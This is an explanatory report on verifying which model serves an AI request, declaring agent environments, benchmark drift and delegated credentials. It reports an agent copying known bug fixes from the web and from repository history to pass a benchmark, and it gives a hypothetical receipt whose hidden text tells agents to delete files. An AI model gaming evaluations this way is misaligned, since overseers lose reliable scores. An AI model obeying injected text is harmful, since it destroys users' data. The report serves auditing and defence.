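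Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the popular services. Each offered the same eight models, which made 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a few carefully chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. For three more, the match was correct, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official service. To check the tool, they built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions.

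The individual matches are less convincing than the total. At two services, the model offered as "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, solved 3% of the same problems. Either the match is wrong or these services sent different questions to different models. At the third service, the model offered as "GPT-5-mini" matched the full GPT-5, which a cheating service would have little reason to substitute because it costs more. The audit is good evidence that many endpoints did not behave like the official ones, but weaker evidence of which models they ran. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports but does not prove a backend's identity, and they do not extend their results to the other 14 services.

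The audit also found that checking a model's identity can miss a large drop in performance. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity check at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was 84% at Google and about 37% at the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off.

### Inferring the model from its answers

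A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and text by one model usually contains some tokens that another would find unlikely. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use this to look for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model and proceeds as follows:

1. Send the endpoint 200 different prompts and save the answers.
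2. Run the claimed model locally over each answer. For each token, compute the surprisal *s* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the local model gave to that token.
3. Compare this with what the model would expect of its own text. If *H* is the expected surprisal at a given position and σ² its variance, the score of the whole answer is *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ². The claimed model's own answers should score around 0, and another model's answers tend to score higher.
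4. Allow for the provider's temperature, the setting for how random the output is. The auditor doesn't know it, so the method picks the one temperature that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero.
5. Count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the endpoint if there are too many.

Step 4 works because a change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few odd ones. It doesn't remove every legitimate difference, because some providers penalise repeated words or add a default prompt, which can also make the right model's text look unusual. To set the limit in step 5, Mei and colleagues therefore generated answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They chose a limit that at most about 5% of batches from the claimed model would exceed under any of these configurations, which came to between 5 and 8 odd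 answers in 200. When they left the repetition penalties out of this set, the test flagged the endpoint of Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits with short answers, compared with 3.5% when the penalties were included.

The evaluation covered 143,955 responses. None of the 26 honest endpoints with ordinary settings had a false-alarm rate above 0.069. Power, the probability of flagging a real substitution, was measured in 16 scenarios that varied the claimed model, the substitute and the type of request. With 10% of answers substituted and 200 requests, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16. All three exceptions replaced Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. In one of them, power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

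Mei and colleagues simulated the substitutions by mixing real answers from the substitute models with answers they generated locally from the claimed model. The figure of 0.069 excludes endpoints with unusual settings. One honest provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The test also flagged three endpoints, which used 4-bit weights and seemed to ignore the requested temperature, in 34% to 53% of audits with long answers.

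### What different tests assume

Developers of closed models do not release their weights, so API-TAIL cannot audit a service that claims to offer Claude or GPT. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which needs only text. The auditor prompts the service for random numbers or strings, such as a coin flip, because each model's answers to such prompts are biased in characteristic ways. The auditor first collects answers from an endpoint known to serve the claimed model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to distinguish the models.

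IRIS can also estimate the share of traffic that goes to a substitute. If the classifier flags as odd 2% of the real model's answers, 62% of the substitute's and 8% of the answers under audit, the estimated share is (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02), or 10%. This works only if the auditor sampled the substitute beforehand. Otherwise the method gives a lower bound.

CertClaim tests claims about which model a coding agent uses. Providers of these agents often control the reasoning mode and part of the prompt, so Lu and colleagues include a list of permitted configurations in the claim, which they call a "deployment contract". The auditor gives the service coding tasks and separate probes, then compares the results with the claimed model's behaviour in each permitted configuration. The claim fails only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence.

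| | API-TAIL | IRIS | CertClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | The claimed model's weights | A trusted endpoint for the claimed model, and samples from likely substitutes | Trial runs of the claimed model in every permitted configuration |
| What counts as honest | Behaviour within the range of 16 to 19 configurations | Behaviour like that of the trusted endpoint | One of 6 to 9 listed configurations, kept throughout the audit |
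| Detection of partial substitution | At least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% substituted | 0.85 on average with 30% substituted, for pairs of models that the probes can separate | 0.71 to 1.00 with 25% to 30% substituted |

The detection rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, the amounts of data and the shares of substituted traffic all differ. How each method defines an honest provider matters more. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare providers that served the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to real differences in compression and low-level software. Those flags are correct if the user wants to know whether two hosts produce the same distribution of text, but they are false alarms if the user only wants to know whether a host has swapped the model.

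Lu and colleagues tried six existing tests on honest services. When a service had switched reasoning off, three of the tests, including IRIS, rejected it in every audit. Collecting more data can make this worse, because a larger sample makes a legitimate difference easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services only with the default configuration, the average rate of false accusations rose from 24% with one batch of tasks to 37% with four. When they compared the services with every permitted configuration, the rate stayed below 4%.

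The contract solves this problem only if it is correct. Lu and colleagues wrote theirs from public information such as model documentation, and an honest provider could still fail the check by using a setting the contract doesn't list. For closed models, the reference data come from the developer's own service, so an auditor can check a reseller against Anthropic but has no independent reference for checking Anthropic itself.

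A dishonest provider may also recognise the audit and answer it with the real model. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits recognised at least 99.6% of audits that used invented coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of audits whose tasks came from real issues in the same software projects as ordinary users' requests.

### Exposure, detection and a single past run

Suppose a provider sends each request to a substitute model with probability *r*, choosing independently each time. All *n* requests in a run reach the right model with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*, so at least one answer comes from the substitute with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. For *r* = 0.1 and *n* = 30, a modest number of calls for an agent, that probability is about 96%, and on average three answers come from the substitute.

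That is the probability of getting at least one answer from the substitute, and the probability of noticing it is much lower. With 200 requests, the chance of avoiding the substitute is less than one in a billion. Yet in API-TAIL's hardest case with short answers, 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution only a third of the time. Most of the older model's answers looked like something the newer one could have written.

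The formula also assumes that the provider chooses the model separately for each request. If the provider instead chooses once per conversation, a run of one conversation has a 10% chance of exposure, and if it is exposed, the substitute writes all 30 answers.

An audit of many requests can't certify one earlier run, because it tests different requests and the provider may have changed its routing in between. Even if an auditor established that a provider never substitutes more than 5% of requests, a run of 30 calls could still have a 79% chance of including a substituted answer. A failed audit also doesn't show which answers were substituted.

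An investigator with open weights could score the run's saved answers, but the claimed model also occasionally writes an answer that scores above 3, and 30 answers is a small sample. The scores also depend on the full prompt, including anything the provider added. It is better to test the endpoint repeatedly around the time of important runs, roughly as Zhang and colleagues recommend to researchers who use resellers. Repeated testing makes a long-running substitution harder to miss, but it gives evidence about the endpoint, not about any particular answer.

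### Hardware attestation and signed statements

Linking an answer to a model requires evidence created when the model answered, which hardware attestation can provide. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, which is isolated even from the machine's owner. The hardware computes a digest of the software loaded there and signs it with a key protected by the chip. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the digest with the expected one. If the software also checks the digest of the weights before loading them, and signs each answer with a key that never leaves the environment, the customer can link each answer to those weights.

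This still requires trusting that the chip maker designed the isolation correctly and kept its keys safe, and that nobody with physical access to the machine has broken in. Someone also has to review the software behind the expected digest and make sure that it doesn't pass requests to another machine. With a closed model, the customer can confirm that the same file of weights answered in March and April, but has only the developer's word that this file is the advertised model. The provider also has to build all of this, and Lu and colleagues rule out this approach for their purposes because users of coding agents cannot count on the provider's cooperation.

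A signed provider statement is simpler. For each answer, the provider would sign a short record containing digests of the request and the response, the exact model version and the time. The signature proves that whoever holds the provider's key made the statement. It doesn't prove that the statement is true, so the customer has to trust the provider's honesty, its internal routing records and its protection of the key. Anthropic's promise that the weights behind a model ID never change requires similar trust, but it is a general promise that isn't tied to any particular answer.

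Signed statements would be most useful against dishonest resellers. A reseller can write any name it likes in an ordinary model field, but it can't produce the developer's signature. It also can't attach a genuine signature to another model's answer, because the digest wouldn't match. A drawback is that the customer's digest of the request also wouldn't match if an honest intermediary added its own instructions to the request.

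Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose an intermediate method for services that show a summary of the model's reasoning next to the answer. For each model, a trusted auditor trains a small add-on that makes these summaries favour a secret set of tokens. The auditor can later count those tokens without access to the provider's servers. The method works only if the auditor keeps the set secret and the provider cannot extract the add-on or imitate its effect. It also checks only the summary, so a provider could have the claimed model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

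## Declaring the environment and the assumptions

The same model in the same harness can succeed on one machine and fail on another because a library is missing, memory runs out or the network blocks a website. Software can recreate the environment from its declaration. A run also depends on conditions that these declarations don't normally cover, such as the unit of a number or the age of a document, and people have to record those separately.

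### From a declaration to a running environment

Suppose the developers of the currency converter use a coding agent to fix a bug in it. Their environment declaration might look like this (an invented example, with the digests cut short):

```yaml
image: registry.example.com/converter-dev@sha256:4be1...
platform: linux/amd64
lockfile:
  file: requirements.lock
  digest: sha256:a20f...
repository:
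  commit: 3f9c2e1
  history: removed
network:
  default: deny
  allow: [packages.example.com]
clock:
  source: host
  timezone: UTC
resources:
  cpus: 2
  memory_guaranteed: 2GiB
  memory_limit: 6GiB
  time_limit: 30m
```

Coding agents often work in a *container*, a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine and gives its own set of files. Those files come from an *image*, a packaged copy of an operating system's files, a programming language and some libraries. It takes several steps to get from the declaration to a working agent:

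1. Somebody builds the image, usually from a Dockerfile, which is a list of commands such as "install Python". An installer turns version ranges into exact versions and writes them to a *lockfile*, along with the versions of all the further packages that those packages need.
2. The host machine downloads the image and checks it against the declared digest.
3. The container runtime starts the container with its processor and memory limits. The guaranteed memory is reserved for the container from the start. If the container exceeds the hard limit, the runtime kills it.
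4. A setup script copies in the repository at the declared commit, which is one saved state of the code. It may include the record of other commits or leave it out.
5. A proxy, a program that all network traffic has to pass through, enforces the network rules.
6. The harness starts the agent.

The *realised environment* is what actually existed during the run. Menzo and colleagues want researchers to preserve it alongside the declared one. The easiest way is to use a script that runs at the start and end of the run and lists the installed packages, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the processor, the limits in force and the time. The script should also list the names of any secrets in the container, but not their values.

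### Where the realised environment differs

A Dockerfile is a much weaker declaration than an image digest, because the same commands can produce different files on different days. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles. Only 56% produced an image, and only 2.7% of those images were byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt. Changes to the build infrastructure raised that share to about 21%. Much of the remaining variation came from leftover caches, logs and floating versions. A stray log file will rarely affect an agent, but a different library version might. *Taming the Drift* (2026), a study of how to repair Dockerfiles that break as software evolves, attributed 65.4% of 1,040 cases to the application's own dependencies and build process, and 15.1% to the underlying system.

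Keeping the built image avoids these problems, but a container still uses the host's kernel, processor and clock, so two hosts can run the same image differently. The installed packages can also change after the container starts. *Modelstamp* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a saved machine-learning model file is intact but the library that reads it has changed. The software records the package versions when a model is saved and compares them with the installed versions before the model is loaded. One test case updates scikit-learn from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2 and changes six unrelated packages, and the check should report only scikit-learn.

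Agents are not very reliable at declaring what their code needs. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three coding agents write 300 projects and ran each in a clean environment with only the dependencies the agent had listed. Of these, 68.3% worked, ranging from 89.2% for Python to 44.0% for Java. On average, a project used 13.5 times as many packages at runtime as the agent had declared. The projects that failed to start are better evidence of missing declarations than this ratio, because one declared package normally brings in others, and a lockfile would list them all.

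A good test of a declaration is to destroy the environment and rebuild it from the declared files. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) grades agents this way on 136 tasks that involve getting an application running on servers. When the agent submits its work, the harness keeps only the configuration files that the task allows, deletes the live system and sets everything up again, so any service that the agent started by hand and never wrote into a file is lost. Seven models passed all the checks on 52.9% to 75.0% of the tasks, though many failures were ordinary configuration mistakes. The test takes little effort right after a run, when somebody can still look at the original environment and see what is missing.

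### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, each with recommended memory and processors. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Its cluster guaranteed each container the recommended resources but also capped it at that amount, so a brief spike in memory use was enough to kill the container. The leaderboard used a different provider, which tolerated such spikes.

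Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The results it gives for three of them show two different effects:

| Configuration | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8% | Baseline |
| 3x | 2.1% | Within noise of the baseline |
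| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

Up to 3x, the extra headroom prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. The agent could now use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some models first install the standard Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

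The 6-point gap is between the most extreme settings and is specific to this benchmark. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends declaring the guarantee and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores are about the same at both. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guarantee worked. Anthropic and the leaderboard started from the same per-task numbers, so an investigator also needs to know how the runtime enforced the limit. In a trace, a container killed for running out of memory may look like a command that stopped, and without a record of the kill, somebody could easily blame the model.

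Time limits also affect scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a repaired version of the same benchmark and found that more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. With GPT 5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than a simpler one under the normal limit. Most of that gap disappeared when both harnesses had up to 32 times as long, which suggests that Codex's advantage was mainly speed.

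### Repository history and internet access

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of real software bugs that developers have already fixed, so an agent may be able to find the fixes. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports a study of how often this happens, conducted at Cursor, which makes the coding agent of the same name. An automated auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. In 57% of them, the agent had found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the repository's history, which included the later commit that fixed the bug.

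Jain then reran the benchmark in a stricter environment. Before the agent starts, the harness deletes the repository's history and creates a new repository with a single commit. It restores the original history only for scoring. The network blocks everything by default, and a proxy lets through only requests to approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

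The auditor classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successes as retrieved, which is about 55% of all tasks, yet the score fell by only 14 points in the stricter environment. So the model looked up answers to many bugs it could have solved without them. A trace of an agent finding the fix is therefore not evidence that the agent needed it. The 14-point drop is only an estimate of how much the leaks raised the score, because the stricter environment also blocked ordinary documentation. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

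Sometimes the environment revealed the answer less directly. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, but the image was built after the bug had been fixed. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, so it concluded that a fix already existed and searched for it. Declaring only the repository's commit would not have revealed this problem, because the installed copy was separate from the source code under repair.

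The study also shows a drawback of keeping old images. The maintainers of SWE-bench had already removed future commits from their official images, but Cursor was using copies from before that change. A digest would have confirmed that these copies were unaltered without revealing the flaw. Jain calls the proxy a best-effort control, and even the stricter environment may expose the fix, since an approved package registry can offer a later release of the same software that contains it.

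Internet access is still fine in ordinary work, where a developer would be glad if the agent found an existing fix. But "network: on" is too vague for a declaration, which should list the addresses the agent could reach and the commits it could see.

### When the reference solution stops working

An environment can also stop working while nobody is using it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format, and as a check they ran each benchmark's published reference solutions against its own tests. In several benchmarks some of these solutions failed. Shi and colleagues say the usual reason was that the environment had drifted since the benchmark's release, while the solution itself was fine. The specific cases they list are more varied:

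| Benchmark | Reference solutions that passed | Reported cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99.2% | Data or infrastructure errors |
| SWT-Bench | 97.7% | A parsing rule that found no tests in nine tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 97% | 15 invalid solutions, and 9 that exceeded the time limit |
| ScienceAgentBench | 93.1% | The other tasks needed a graphics processor |
| GSO, which measures speed | 87.3% | Timing that varied from run to run |

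Most of these are problems with hardware, time limits or the tests themselves, so the table is weak evidence of drift. Buchanan and colleagues found stronger evidence when they audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 within months of its release. Of its 89 tasks, 28 needed repair, 12 of them because a package, an outside service or a web page had changed. Both people and AI models had carefully reviewed the tasks before release.

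AI reviewers are not very good at spotting drift by reading. Buchanan and colleagues had three inexpensive models label the defects in each task, and the models' agreement on which tasks had drifted was only 0.21 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers rely instead on rebuilding the environment and running the reference solution. A team that uses agents for ordinary work could similarly keep one small task with a known answer and run it before anything important. This catches drift that breaks the task, but it can miss a change that only slightly alters a result.

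For packages, the most thorough protection is to store copies. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, describes doing this for seven Terminal-Bench tasks that kept hitting public registries' download limits, after which failures caused by those limits fell sharply. Someone then has to keep the copies up to date, as with any other pinned component.

### Assumptions that no package list shows

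An *assumption* here is a condition that the result relied on and that somebody could have got wrong. Suppose the expense agent processes a hotel bill from Paris. Every package and every setting might match the declaration, and the claim could still be wrong for any of these reasons:

| Kind of assumption | In the hotel claim | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Use the day's rate" means the day of payment, not the day of the claim | The instruction and the reading the agent adopted |
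| Remembered facts | A note from an earlier session says the employee is based in London | The note, its source and its date |
| Retrieved documents | The travel policy is the current one | The version and a digest of the text |
| Data freshness | The exchange rate is from that day | When the service published the rate, and whether it came from a cache |
| Units | The amount is in euros, not cents | The unit, next to the number |
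| Domain of validity | The policy applies to trips abroad | The conditions under which the rule holds |

Some of these are easier to recover than others. A prompt in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) instructs a model to extract the assumptions behind a generated scientific report and sort them into four groups: assumptions stated in the report, settings recorded in the execution log, choices the analysis needed but nobody specified, and decisions that remain unknown. The model has to support its findings with exact quotations from the report or the log. A separate group for unknown decisions is sensible because a model asked to explain a result otherwise tends to supply a plausible reason. In the hotel claim, the log might show that the agent requested the rate on 14 November, but it would not show whether the agent had considered any other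 date.

The people who check the work also make assumptions. One Terminal-Bench task asked agents to speed up a database query, and its tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions never mentioned. Shi and colleagues found that SWE-Bench Pro's grader silently rejects a correct solution if the file doesn't end with a line break. An investigator who saw only the test result would conclude that the agent had failed the task.

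### What the agent could read and what it did read

A declaration might list a folder of 4,000 company documents that the agent could access. This helps establish what the agent could have leaked, but is little help in finding what influenced the hotel claim, because the harness probably put only a few of the documents into the model's context. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes recording the passages that entered the context, with their identifiers and lengths, rather than everything the agent could have searched. The same applies to memory. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a shared memory for coding agents, the complete log of past work stays on disk and an agent requests part of it, such as the last 20 events or those on one topic, so the log can contain old decisions that the agent has never seen.

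*ContextNest* (2026) describes software that supplies documents to agents and logs which versions it returned. For a live source, such as a list of open support tickets, the log also includes the tool that fetched it, a digest of the result and whether the result came from a cache. From this log, someone could establish that the expense agent received last year's travel policy although this year's was in the same folder. The log covers only what was delivered, so, as with skills, it doesn't establish whether the text affected what the model did.

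A complete record of the context can also be long and mostly irrelevant. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) examined the last request that two search agents sent to their model in each run. For the agent that used keyword search, 85.0% of the text came from documents it had found, and 74.4% came from documents that annotators had not marked as evidence for the answer. Some of that text may still have helped, for instance by ruling out a wrong candidate. The last request may also omit text the model read earlier, because the harness may have dropped or summarised it. Reconstructing the model's input at a particular step therefore requires the request from that step.

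### Scientific contracts

When an agent combines tools from different developers, wrong assumptions often enter where one tool's output becomes another's input. Suppose a physicist asks an agent to count Z bosons, particles with a mass of about 91.2 GeV. The first tool calculates each candidate's mass and returns it in MeV, a unit a thousand times smaller, so a typical value is 91,200. The second tool keeps candidates between 80 and 100, because its author worked in GeV. Both tools' schemas describe the mass only as a "float", so the harness accepts the call. The second tool then rejects every candidate, and the agent reports that the data contain no Z bosons. This error occurs without a crash, even though the manifest and lockfile are correct.

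Menzo and colleagues propose that each tool should also have a *machine-readable scientific contract*, which states the scientific properties that the tool requires of its inputs and guarantees for its outputs. For these two tools, the relevant lines could be:

```yaml
# pair-mass, version 1.2
provides:
  mass: {quantity: hep/invariant-mass@1, unit: MeV}

# z-selector, version 3.0
requires:
  mass: {quantity: hep/invariant-mass@1, unit: GeV}
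```

The prefix "hep/" and the "@1" identify the vocabulary and its version, so that two groups don't use the same word for different things. A program called a compatibility resolver compares the two contracts before the data pass from one tool to the other, and reaches one of four results:

- Compatible: both tools use GeV, and the data go straight through.
- Convertible: the units differ, but somebody has registered an adapter that divides by 1,000. This is the result for the example above.
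- Incompatible: the properties conflict and no adapter exists. The first tool might calculate masses from simulated particles before they reach a detector, while the second requires detector measurements.
- Unresolved: the first tool doesn't declare a unit, so a person has to find out.

Some properties depend on how the agent calls a tool. If the first tool let the caller choose the unit, for example, the resolver would attach the choice to the output file and check it again at each later handoff. The contracts can stay out of the model's context to save room. The agent and the physicist would see only the mismatches, the available conversions and the open questions.

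Besides units, a contract could cover reference frames, the approximations behind a calculation and the range in which it is valid. But it can only cover properties that somebody thought to declare, and a false contract can introduce errors. If the author of the first tool switched its output to GeV and forgot to update the contract, the resolver would approve a division by 1,000 and create the error it was meant to prevent. Menzo and colleagues present the contracts as one possible solution. Particle physics has no shared vocabulary for them yet, and the field's earlier efforts to record such information proved hard to maintain.

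### Assumptions in code that the agent writes

Contracts work for tools with fixed behaviour, but an agent that writes its own analysis program makes many small choices that no contract lists. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, Hammad and Nojiri (2026) try to expose these choices by checking before and after the model writes the code.

The physicist writes a task card that lists the required selections and plots. A model picks out at most three ambiguous phrases, explains why each matters and offers two readings. The physicist chooses one reading for each phrase. Other models then write the program, run it and repair it until it works. A *tracer* follows each requested quantity back through the code to the data it came from and writes out the chain. Finally, a *critique* step compares these chains with the task card and lists mismatches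 and hidden choices for a person to review.

One test case shows why a working program isn't enough. The task card required the program to discard any collision that contained a b-jet, a spray of particles from a bottom quark. It didn't specify whether to count every b-jet or only those that passed the usual requirements on momentum and direction. One generated program applied the requirements and another counted all b-jets, so they could keep different collisions. The programs also differed on whether to fill the plots before or after the final selection. Both readings were reasonable, and the numbers alone would not have shown which one a program had used. A third discrepancy was a mistake. The card specified the angle between a pair of tau particles and a pair of jets, but one program calculated the angle between a single tau and a single jet, and it also ran without errors.

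The evidence comes from five analyses in one field, and the tracer and critique are language models that can overlook things. The tracer needed a long, carefully tuned prompt to work with small models, and Hammad and Nojiri advise users not to shorten it without testing. Their own work also has the problem their paper addresses, because they used ChatGPT to help classify the ambiguity reports but did not record the model version or the prompts. They say this step can't be fully reconstructed.

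Once people have settled such choices, they can store them in files that later runs reuse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, did this for simulations of liquid flowing through fuel injectors. Their *case bundle* holds the solver settings, the scripts that prepare the geometry, the definitions of the measured quantities and the review notes. Engineers checked the first three designs closely, because a simulation can finish normally with the wrong geometry or physical assumptions. The agent then applied the same procedure to 137 more. The installed version of the simulation software lacked a function for measuring flow, so the agent calculated the flow another way. The missing function thus changed the definition of a result, and the change is traceable only because the bundle includes the script.

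### What no declaration can fix

A declaration can fix which copy of a file the agent receives, but not the contents of a website or service that somebody else runs. The converter's exchange-rate service may correct yesterday's figures, and a news page may change between two visits in the same run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, points out that even a list of forbidden sites needs constant maintenance, because copies of benchmark questions keep appearing on new websites.

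Outside services also vary in speed. Anthropic's staff had the impression that scores on coding tasks changed with the time of day, probably because its model interface responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure the effect. A slow response can push a run over its time limit even when every declared setting is unchanged. Ding and colleagues pinned their software versions and logged the agents' network requests, but still list network timing and process scheduling as sources of variation.

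For these dependencies, the declaration should mark the source as live, and the harness should save the response with the source's address, the time and a digest. If a rate service later disputes the figure in the hotel claim, the saved response is evidence of what the agent received. With only the address, an investigator would find the current page, which may look normal.

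## Recording credentials and delegated authority

An inventory of a container can list the names of the passwords and keys inside it. To find out who authorised an action, an investigator also needs to know what each credential allowed, who granted that access, and which credential the agent used for that action.

### Tokens and scopes

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *authentication*, which confirms who somebody is, from *authorisation*, which determines what they may do. For example, an employee authenticates by logging in to the company's file store with a password, and an authorisation rule lets them read receipts but not payroll files.

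An agent with the employee's password could do everything the employee can. Many services therefore support OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access. A calendar app, for example, can use it to read a traveller's flights from an airline's website. The traveller logs in to an *authorisation server* and approves the request, and the server gives the app an *access token*, a string the app attaches to each request to the airline. The token's permissions, such as "read itineraries", are called *scopes*. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anybody who has a copy. The app may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens while the traveller is offline.

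### Authority held, presented and used

Suppose an employee, Maria, lets the expense agent read her receipts. A developer started the agent from a terminal that contained an administrator key for the whole file store, and the agent uses that key to open one receipt.

The authority the agent *held* is everything its credentials allowed, in this case Maria's permission and full control of the file store. The authority it *presented* is what the credential on that request allowed, which was full control. The authority it *used* was permission to read one file. A log that recorded only the authority used would look harmless, even though the agent made the request with a key that could have deleted every file in the company.

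An inventory of credentials, taken at the start of the run and updated when somebody grants a new one, shows what the agent held. The harness can log which credential it attached to each request, and the service's log shows which operation the service carried out. After an accident, the inventory is the record to use when deciding which credentials to revoke.

### A delegated request, step by step

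Agents also pass work to each other. Suppose Maria asks the expense agent to prepare her November claim, and it gives the job of reading the receipts to a second agent, the receipt reader, which gets them from the file store. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, standardise a procedure called token exchange that suits this situation:

1. Maria logs in and agrees that the expense agent may read her receipts, read her calendar and submit claims until 10:00. The authorisation server issues a token for this.
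2. The expense agent sends the task to the receipt reader, with a token that is valid only for requests to the receipt reader.
3. The receipt reader sends the authorisation server two tokens. The *subject token* is the one it has just received, which identifies Maria as the person on whose behalf it is asking. The *actor token* proves its own identity. It asks for permission to read receipts in the file store.
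4. The server checks both tokens. The subject token may have a `may_act` field, which names a party that is allowed to act for Maria. The server then issues a new token, valid for five minutes.
5. The receipt reader presents the new token to the file store, which checks it and returns the receipts.

The contents of the new token might look like this (an invented example):

```json
{
  "jti": "7f3a-0192",
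  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "scope": "receipts.read",
  "exp": 1796115900,
  "act": {
    "sub": "receipt-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `jti` | The token's own identifier |
| `iss` (issuer) | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` (subject) | The person on whose behalf the agent acts |
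| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | The permissions |
| `exp` (expiry) | When the token stops working, here 09:05 on 1 December 2026 |
| `act` (actor) | The agent now acting, with earlier agents nested inside |

If the receipt reader had sent no actor token, the result could only have been what Jones and colleagues call *impersonation*. The new token would have named Maria but no agent, and the file store's log would have shown her reading her own receipts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that agents that operate a user's browser cause the same problem, because the website cannot tell them from the user.

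The standard leaves open several things that matter to an investigator. The server decides whether to include the actor. A client can ask for narrower scopes than it had before, but doesn't have to. The new token also isn't tightly linked to the old one, so if Maria withdraws her permission at 09:01, the receipt reader may still be able to read her files until 09:05.

South and colleagues propose using one token for the user's identity, one for the agent's, and a *delegation token* that refers to both, for instance by their digests. The user signs the delegation token, which makes it stronger evidence that the user approved this agent than the exchange above, where an investigator has to trust the server. The delegation token can also contain a summary of the agent's goal and an address for logs.

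South and colleagues also consider agents that delegate in ordinary language. For example, a project-management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and describes what the user has authorised. Bob replies with a structured version of that permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Alice or the user approves it, and it goes into the log. The log then contains both Alice's description and Bob's interpretation of it. But a model can mistranslate the description, and a person reviewing a long policy can miss the mistake. South and colleagues argue for this design but don't test it in a deployed system.

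### Working out the effective permission

Suppose one of Maria's receipts contains hidden text telling agents to delete duplicates, and in step 3 the receipt reader also asks for permission to delete files. Whether it should get this depends on the whole chain:

| Link | Read receipts | Delete receipts | Read calendar | Submit claims | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's own account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No limit |
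| Maria's grant to the expense agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 10:00 |
| The receipt reader's own account | Yes | Yes | No | No | No limit |

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permissions along the chain, counting only those that have not expired. If *Cᵢ(t)* is the set of unexpired permissions at link *i* at time *t*, the effective permission is

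*E(t) = C₁(t) ∩ C₂(t) ∩ … ∩ Cₙ(t)*.

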